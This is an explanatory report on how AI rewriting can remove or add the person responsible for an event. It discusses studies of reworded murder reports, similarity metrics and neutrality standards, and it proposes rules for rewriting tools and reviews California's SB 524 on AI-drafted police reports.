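|---|---|---|
| Active verb of killing | "He killed her" | 3.90 |
| Noun for the killing | "The murder" | 2.01 |
| Passive verb of killing | "She was killed" | 1.95 |
| Intransitive verb | "She died" | 1.87 |
| Noun for a disaster | "The tragedy" | 1.32 |

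Active sentences scored far higher than the rest, and passives scored no higher than nouns like "murder". But these were real news sentences, so they differed in content as well as grammar. The table also doesn't separate passives that name the killer from those that don't.

Minnema and colleagues then trained several language models to predict the ratings. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. One of the best models, a small Italian one, scored 0.61 for blame on the murderer, 0.60 for whether a person caused the death and 0.65 for focus on the murderer.

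In their later study of rewriting, Minnema and colleagues used this model to score the sentences that GPT-3 and mBART produced. The model ranked the seven systems in almost the same order as the four human raters, swapping only second and third place. This is encouraging for comparisons between systems, where errors on individual sentences can average out.

The model is less useful for a single sentence. Its typical error across all the questions was about 0.47 standard deviations. The best GPT-3 prompt raised the average blame score by only 0.62, so an error on one sentence could hide most of such a change or falsely suggest one.

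It also did badly on questions that matter for agentless wording. Its R² was only 0.24 for blame on the victim and −0.07, slightly worse than guessing the average, for whether the sentence presented the death as caused by nobody. A sentence like "A tragedy occurred" may change the impression that somebody caused the death.

The predictions also depend heavily on vocabulary. A model that only counted words reached 0.49 for blame on the murderer. In the better model, "killer", "murderer" and "ex" were among the words that raised the predicted blame most. An AI editor might therefore raise the score by changing "the man" to "the killer", even if the sentence still didn't describe him killing anyone.

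Minnema and colleagues advise against using the model on other subjects. A version for hospital reports would need ratings of hospital reports, ideally from people who read them at work.

### AI judges and human readers

A researcher can also ask a general-purpose AI model whether a text presents the nurse as having given the wrong dose. The model can handle nouns and paraphrases that a parser gets wrong. But the answer may depend on which model is used, as Phan and colleagues found when they measured political bias.

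The grammar of a text may also affect how well a model processes it. *Lost in Reordering* (Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues, 2026) switched active sentences to passive, and passive to active, in school-level maths problems in Hindi and Malayalam. All five models tested then solved fewer problems. In Hindi, the drop ranged from 0.4 percentage points for Qwen3-30B to 29 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Another AI model had converted the sentences, which may have made some of the problems unclear. The tested models were also fairly small, and solving maths problems is different from judging responsibility. Still, a judge that finds agents more easily in active sentences would wrongly report lost agents whenever an editor used the passive. Researchers can test for this by giving the judge matched pairs such as "The nurse gave the wrong dose" and "The wrong dose was given by the nurse".

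A judge will probably be more reliable answering a narrow question about one event than rating a whole text for fairness. It shouldn't be told which version is the rewrite. Using a different model from the one that did the editing is also sensible, because a model may not flag the kinds of changes it tends to make itself.

None of these tools can show whether a shift changes whom people blame. To test that, researchers have to give the source text to some readers and the rewrite to others, and ask both groups separate questions about cause, blame and punishment.

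Such experiments need many readers when the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a study needs roughly 16/*d*² readers for each version. That is 64 readers per version for an effect as large as the one in the English restaurant fire story (*d* = 0.5), and about 4,400 for the average effect in Posavec's 13 Croatian stories (*d* = 0.06).

Testing every rewrite on readers is therefore unrealistic. Researchers could instead use coding to find the most common shifts, then test those in many stories. They could also tell half of the readers that a model had edited the text, to see whether those readers pay less attention to its wording.

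### Why similarity scores mislead

Developers often use a similarity score to check whether a rewrite has kept the original's meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a formula compares the two lists. The usual formula, cosine similarity, gives 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) used this method on 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research paper abstracts. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro either to rephrase each text or to improve its grammar and syntax. About 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four people also compared 20 of the rewritten stories with their originals and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average.

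Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models kept the core content. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the published version of the study, similarly describes the rewrites as largely keeping the original meaning. The rewrites may well preserve the main topic and events, but that doesn't show that the actors kept their roles.

In a story that Sourati and colleagues print about a person tied to a chair, the writer's phrase "my mid-section could still twist" became "I could still twist my mid-section". The change makes the narrator the agent, which is harmless here. But in a nurse's incident report, changing "my elbow hit the vial" to "I hit the vial with my elbow" could make an accident sound more like something the nurse did.

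A simple version of the calculation shows why the score is so forgiving. Instead of an embedding, take a list of how often each word occurs:

- "The wrong dose was given by the nurse" contains "the" twice and six other words once.
- "The wrong dose was given" contains five words once each.

To get the cosine similarity, multiply the two counts for each word and add up the results, which gives 6. Then divide by the lengths of the two lists, √10 and √5:

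6 / (√10 × √5) ≈ 0.85

The sentence has lost its only actor and still scores 0.85. In a 100-word note, the same deletion would lower the score even less, to about 0.98 if every word occurred once. "The nurse injured the doctor" and "The doctor injured the nurse" would score a perfect 1 because they contain the same words.

Unlike word counts, embeddings can register some differences in word order. But they can still score a text as very similar to the original when its sentence structure is lost. When Nhayakkat and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of their maths problems, the average similarity to the originals was still between 0.87 and 0.99, depending on the language and the embedding model. Hindi and Malayalam allow freer word order than English, but not complete scrambling.

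A high responsibility score can be a sign that a rewrite has failed to preserve the original content. Minnema and colleagues tested systems meant to make killers seem more responsible, and the system that best preserved the content had the lowest responsibility score.

Their automatic results show the same problem. An mBART version that mostly copied its source scored 0.725 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Real news sentences about the same events scored only 0.015, though readers found them more incriminating. Similarity scores can help researchers find rewrites that have lost most of their content, but someone still has to check the actors in the rest.

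### Controls for a fair test

Models can give a different answer each time, so each source text needs several runs. Minnema and colleagues found that GPT-3's output varied even when the prompt stayed the same. The researcher should average the runs for each source text before calculating the interval, because running 100 sentences five times doesn't produce 500 independent observations.

The test should also include several ordinary requests, such as "polish this", "shorten this" and "make this more professional". Researchers should publish the results for each one separately. An overall average could hide that a model keeps nearly every agent when it polishes a text but loses many when it makes one sound professional.

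To test whether an actor's identity matters, the researcher can swap the roles in each sentence and have the model rewrite it again, as long as the event is plausible both ways. This works for "The officer shoved the protester" but not for "The officer arrested the protester." The two sets of sentences are now paired, not independent, so the researcher should subtract the protester's score from the officer's within each pair and calculate the interval from those differences.

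Someone also has to check every gained agent against the known facts. In the invented police example, the rewrites named two officers as agents where the source text hadn't. If both accusations were false, they would still offset two of the 22 losses, changing the shift from −22 points to −20. These errors would make the model look slightly better, so falsely added agents need a separate count.

Finally, the tool needs to be tested on texts in which responsibility has not shifted. A person can create these by paraphrasing some of the source texts, changing the vocabulary, sentence length and order of information but keeping every agent. If the tool reports a shift for these paraphrases, it is detecting changes in style, and a similar result for the AI rewrites may not mean that the AI removed any agents.

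## What should count as neutral rewriting?

No single standard of neutrality suits every document. For a general-purpose tool, the safest default is to keep each actor's role from the source text, tell the user when the text doesn't identify who acted, and list every role that the rewrite changes. The main drawback is that the rewrite preserves any evasion in the source.

### Five standards and three documents

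People could reasonably call a rewrite neutral if it does any of these things:

- keeps every actor's role as in the source text
- follows the author's intention
- names whoever the known facts show to have acted
- treats comparable actors alike
- leaves readers' judgments of blame unchanged

Suppose a user asks a model to make three invented documents clearer:

- A police statement: "Officers responded to a disturbance on Mill Street. A shooting occurred, and a 34-year-old man died."
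- An employee's complaint: "I signed my timesheet on Friday. I think my manager changed it afterwards, because my payslip shows 31 hours instead of 38."
- A hospital incident review: "The wrong dose was given at 2:10 a.m. The pharmacy had stored two vials with similar labels side by side."

Some people know facts that these texts leave out. Body-camera footage shows that an officer shot the man. The payroll log shows that somebody used the manager's password on Saturday. The hospital knows which nurse gave the dose, but the reviewers left her out so that staff will keep reporting mistakes.

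| Standard | Police statement | Complaint | Hospital review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every role | "A shooting occurred" stays | The manager stays the agent, and "I think" stays | The nurse stays out |
| Follow the author's intention | It stays vague if the police wanted that | The accusation stays and may get stronger | The nurse stays out |
| Follow the known facts | "An officer shot the man" | "Somebody used my manager's password" | "A nurse gave the wrong dose" |
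| Treat comparable actors alike | The officer appears as plainly as a civilian would | The manager appears as plainly as the employee | The nurse and the pharmacy both appear, or neither does |
| Leave blame unchanged | Readers blame the officer no more than before | Readers blame the manager as much as before | Readers blame the pharmacy and the unnamed person as much as before |

### Where the standards conflict

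Keeping every actor in the same role preserves the hospital's decision and the employee's accusation, but also the evasion in the police statement. A model that does this might write, "A man died in a shooting on Mill Street after officers responded to a disturbance." Readers still can't tell who fired.

Following the author's intention gives the same result if the police were vague on purpose. But the user may not be the author. A reporter who asks a model to summarise the police statement will publish the summary, and has no duty to help the police stay vague. The model would also have to guess whether the police were being evasive or cautious.

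A model that follows the author's intention could go too far the other way and overstate the complaint. An angry employee may want the strongest possible accusation, so the model might write, "My manager falsified my timesheet." The manager was already the agent, but the new sentence drops "I think" and describes a change as fraud. A rule about keeping roles therefore has to preserve hedges and verb meanings as well as the agent.

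Following the known facts is the surest way to correct the police statement, but it requires information from outside the text. A model without that information may invent an actor, as GPT-3 did with the Italian murder reports. Even real evidence can point to the wrong person, since a colleague might have used the manager's password. In the hospital example, nobody doubts the facts, but adding the nurse would still be a bad edit because it would undo a choice the reviewers made for a good reason.

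Equal treatment is hard to judge from a single document. To test the police statement, a researcher would need a similar statement about a civilian who shot someone and would have to decide whether the two cases are comparable. People could disagree about that, because an officer may have had legal grounds to shoot and a civilian suspect may still face trial.

A model can also treat actors equally by being vague about all of them, much as Phan and colleagues found that uniform caution can look like political balance. "The timesheet was signed and later changed" treats the employee and the manager alike by leaving out both. In the hospital review, "Storage and dosing errors occurred" would be fair to the nurse and the pharmacy but defeat the purpose of the review, because the hospital can't easily fix the storage if the report doesn't show who was in charge of it.

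The last standard, leaving blame unchanged, comes closest to what people worry about, but only an experiment with readers can test it. A rewrite can fail this standard even if it keeps every role. Readers of the US police story held the officer less responsible when the story mentioned that the dead man was reportedly armed. A model that cut this detail would probably make readers blame the officer more, even though the officer's role had not changed.

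If a complaint is so confusing that readers blame the wrong person, a clear rewrite should change whom they blame. Two bad edits can also cancel out. If a model removes the mention of the officer but adds a harsh adjective about the shooting, readers might blame the officer as much as before but have a worse account of what happened.

Keeping roles is the most practical default because a model can do it with only the source text, and a user can check the result by comparing the two versions. But the rule doesn't help decide which omissions in the source are objectionable.

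### When is an omission a fault?

Researchers who study harms from language technology call it *erasure* when a system wrongly leaves out or plays down people, groups or ideas. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who alleges erasure should specify six things. They illustrate their definition with an imagined AI summary of a news article about a police shooting.

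| Component | Meaning | In the police example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what may be missing | The officers' role in the shooting |
| Object of analysis | The text under examination | A summary with the words "He then died in an officer-involved shooting" |
| Base knowledge | The information the text should reflect | The news article |
| Background conditions | A pattern that the text should not repeat | News media playing down deadly force by the police |
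| Alternative | A version that repeats the pattern less | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | How the text plays down the target, compared with the alternative | Wording that obscures who killed him |

Under this definition, anyone who criticizes an omission has to write a better version and give a reason for preferring it. This requirement is useful because every text leaves out almost everything, so calling a sentence incomplete means little on its own.

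Researchers often don't say what they would count as neutral. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure and found that few spelled out a better alternative. One of the nine measured "geographic erasure" by checking how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with each country's name, then comparing the results with where the world's English speakers live. Liu and colleagues ask why the results should match that distribution rather than, for example, where the model's users come from.

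The base knowledge limits what a critic can blame on a model. Liu and colleagues think it is unreasonable to fault a summary for omitting something that wasn't in the source. If a model had only the Mill Street statement, a summary that didn't mention the officer would erase nothing. If the user had also supplied a description of the body-camera footage, the same summary could count as erasure.

Background conditions can change whether leaving someone out of a sentence counts as erasure. In the hospital review, the choice is between "The wrong dose was given" and "A nurse gave the wrong dose". If the hospital has often blamed nurses for badly designed systems, naming the nurse would repeat that harmful pattern, so leaving the nurse out is not erasure. It might be erasure if the hospital has often covered up staff mistakes.

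A critic could reply that this builds a political judgment into the measure. A study of how AI describes the police should arguably test whether its descriptions favour them, rather than assume that news reports are too gentle. Someone who thinks reporters accuse officers too quickly could fill in the same six components and reach the opposite conclusion, preferring "A man died in a shooting involving police" until investigators had finished. Two teams could publish opposite results from the same summaries, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

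Liu and colleagues accept that the comparison is "inherently normative" and want researchers to state their values. That is better than hiding them. The other standards also reflect values. Keeping every role, for example, favours whoever wrote the source text.

Still, the critic has a point about measurement, which researchers can address by reporting their results in two steps. They can first count the agents that the source text names and the rewrite omits, a count that people with opposing politics can check. Researchers can then argue separately about which omissions did harm, and Liu and colleagues' definition is well suited to that argument. The definition also works on a single text, whereas a test of equal treatment needs at least two comparable cases.

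### Norms that writers already follow

Journalists, encyclopedia editors, hospital reviewers and activists have all developed rules for describing events. The rules differ because these groups write for different purposes.

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many US newsrooms use, advises reporters to avoid "officer-involved" and write what happened. If the police use the phrase, reporters should ask who did the shooting, and if they can't find out, they should tell readers so. This is a good way to resolve the conflict over the Mill Street statement. "Police did not identify the shooter in their statement" alerts readers to the gap without accusing anyone. A model can't ask the police, but it can suggest such a sentence to a reporter. It should not write "Police refused to identify the shooter", because the statement contains no refusal.

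Wikipedia's neutrality policy mainly concerns opinions and tone. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, summarise it in five rules:

- Avoid stating opinions as facts.
- Avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts.
- Avoid stating facts as opinions.
- Prefer nonjudgmental language.
- Indicate how prominent opposing views are.

None of the five rules is about who acted. "A shooting occurred" contains no opinion and no judgmental word, so an editor could follow every rule and leave the sentence unchanged. The preference for nonjudgmental language might even lead an editor to change "killed" to "died". The third rule does discourage some unnecessary hedges, since adding "allegedly" to an established fact makes it look like an opinion.

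Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium could apply the policy to 300 Wikipedia passages, some that an editor had flagged as biased and some that an editor had corrected. Even with the best prompt, accuracy was only 64%, while guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-3.5 labelled too many passages biased (83% when it was given no examples), while Mistral-Medium labelled too many neutral.

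Some of the mistakes came from confusing the writer with the person quoted. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged it as biased, although the writer was only describing the advertisement. The same confusion could damage a workplace complaint. If an employee wrote "My manager called me lazy", a model might soften the insult as though it were the employee's own.

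Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to correct 200 biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had removed too. Excluding common words such as "the", it changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four. In one case, an editor deleted only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 made many other changes. With the simpler of two prompts, telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary raised the share of its deletions that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but GPT-4 also missed more of the words the editors had removed.

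The models in these tests are old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models. The results from readers may be less dated. When 147 Americans compared the two kinds of correction without knowing which was which, they picked GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's extra polishing influenced them. People may therefore think a smooth rewrite is neutral without noticing what it removed.

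A neutral tone can also come from vagueness. In one passage, a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim even stronger and keeps it in Wikipedia's own voice. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version, which attributes the claim to the clinic, and "provides services" in another, which drops the claim. "Claims to treat" is the most useful wording for a reader who wants to know what the clinic promises.

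In blame-free incident reviews, many hospitals and airlines leave out names because staff report mistakes more willingly when they don't expect punishment, and because reviewers want to find the conditions that made the mistake likely. But a review can leave out a name and still say that somebody acted. "A nurse gave the wrong dose" names no one, although colleagues might still recognise the nurse if only one was on duty at the time. Reviewers have to weigh that risk because an AI model doesn't have the staff rota.

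Activists who monitor violence against women often prefer sentences that make the killer the subject. *Reimagining Data Work* gives "he killed his wife" as its example of good reporting. A model can often meet this preference without changing who did what, as when it changes "She was killed by her husband" to "Her husband killed her". But it would need evidence to add a killer to "She was found dead".

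Journalists and activists labelled news reports in that study's workshops, but the organisers did not treat the labels as the only correct ones. They wanted to preserve participants' different perspectives but needed some standard labels for a shared dataset, so they worked towards what they call a "tactical consensus". They also left open whether AI should have any part in this kind of reporting. A tool built on these labels would reflect an agreement among people with a particular aim. Newsrooms that share that aim could choose it, but it would be a poor default for a hospital.

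### Rules for a rewriting tool

Keeping roles by default means that if an event stays in the text, so does its agent. A summary may leave out whole events, but it shouldn't shorten "The officer shot the man" to "The man died". The rule should also cover hedges, attributions such as "the manager says", and stated causes such as "because the pharmacy had mislabelled the vial". It would still allow many useful edits, including switching between the active voice and a passive with a by-phrase.

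Users should be able to override the default. The researchers who rewrote Italian murder reports had good reasons to emphasise the killers, and a lawyer may have good reasons to describe a client's conduct more cautiously. A tool can allow both, as long as the user asks for the change and the source text or other evidence supports it.

When the source text doesn't identify who acted, the tool should point this out to the user without filling the gap. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes police software that does something similar when it drafts reports from body-camera audio. Where the audio lacks necessary information, the software adds a marker with the word "INSERT" in square brackets, and an officer who tries to submit a report with a marker still in it gets an error message.

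Such markers are useful because the program works from the audio and can't include anything that nobody said aloud. If two officers silently restrained a man, the recording may not show which of them held his neck. A marker prompts the officer to supply the missing fact. But EFF, a US digital rights group that investigated the program, points out that officers can quickly delete the markers instead, which would leave the gap in the report unmarked.

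A tool that flagged every missing agent would interrupt writers too often. In the titles and abstracts that Poudyal searched, agentless passives alone would trigger an average of about two flags per short text. The tool should flag missing agents only for harmful acts, accusations and duties. In a hospital review, it could prompt the writer just once to confirm whether people were left out on purpose.

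The third rule is to show users each change of role. For the complaint, the tool might display this:

| Source text | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "I think my manager changed it afterwards" | "The timesheet was later altered" | The manager is no longer the agent, and "I think" is gone |
| "I signed my timesheet" | "I signed my timesheet" | Nothing |

Ordinary tracked changes show every altered word, so a user may have to search dozens of harmless edits for the one that removed any mention of the manager. A list of only the changes to who did what would be much shorter. It would also make more sense than requiring a minimum amount of editing, as some police departments do before officers can submit a Draft One report. An officer could meet that requirement by changing adjectives, without checking who pushed whom. Some departments also have the program insert obvious errors that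 officers must remove, but finding one doesn't prove that the officer checked the rest of the report.

A list of agents would miss some important changes. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) contrasts a suspect who "reached toward his waistband" with one who "reached into it". The suspect is the agent of both actions, but the second sounds much more like a man drawing a gun. The tool should also show when it has changed what somebody did.

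Tests of such displays are hard to find, so it is unclear how often users would read them. The displays would also depend on error-prone labelling software, whose mistakes could give users false confidence. A tool should therefore always offer the full source text beside the rewrite and keep both so that others can compare them later.

### Laws on AI-drafted police reports

California's law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, police departments must keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. Each report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. Departments must also record who used the AI and which video or audio it drew on.

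As EFF explains, judges, defence lawyers and auditors can use the saved draft to see which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. Suppose the draft reads "Officer Lee pushed the man, who fell" and the final report reads "The man fell". A lawyer with both versions can ask the officer why the push is missing, but wouldn't know from the final report alone that the draft had mentioned one. An AI might also add a push that never happened, and a tired officer might leave it in. The saved draft would then show that the push came from the AI.

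When EFF first investigated Draft One, before the law passed, the program did not save its drafts. An Axon product manager said this was by design, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon's 2026 guide has a section on a report for retained original drafts, so the company has evidently added a way to keep them.

Reading the final report closely is a poor substitute for seeing the draft. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, describes a study in which 92 senior officers evaluated 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with the AI tool Draft One. The officers had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, but they did no better than chance at identifying which ones involved AI.

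The same reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. But they rated five qualities, and the difference in accuracy (p = 0.038) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for five tests. The ratings also measure only how accurate the reports seemed, and the study did not examine whether AI had changed anyone's role.

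Few other states seem to require as much as California. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares AI laws in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and lists draft retention only for California. According to EFF, a separate Utah law requires a disclaimer on AI-written reports and a statement that the officer checked them for accuracy. SmarterArticles, citing an August 2026 news report, writes that Wyoming has no law requiring police to keep or disclose AI drafts.

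California's law still leaves gaps because it requires police to keep only the first draft. Draft One lets an officer shorten or lengthen a draft, add details, or discard it and try again. An earlier version of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required police to keep every draft and every change a person made to the AI's text. With those records, a reader could have found the exact point at which an actor disappeared.

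The law's larger gap concerns rewriting, because it defines the first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which excludes the officer's own words. Draft One lets officers dictate or type what happened, with or without camera footage, and Axon tells them not to worry about grammar because the program will polish their notes. Axon doesn't store those notes and records only that the officer provided some.

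An officer might dictate, "I pushed him and he hit his head." If the program turned this into "The subject fell and struck his head", the department would have to keep the AI's sentence but not the officer's. A lawyer could compare the AI's draft with the final report and find no difference. The body-camera footage might show the push, but it couldn't show that the AI had removed the officer's admission.

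The law also seems not to cover an officer who types a full report and asks an ordinary chatbot to improve it, because its definition of AI applies to programs that work from camera recordings or dictated reports. This is the simplest case of AI rewriting, and if the department kept the typed version, it would be easy to compare with the final report. A rule meant to reveal shifts in responsibility would have to make departments keep what the officer gave the AI, the AI's first response, and the final report.
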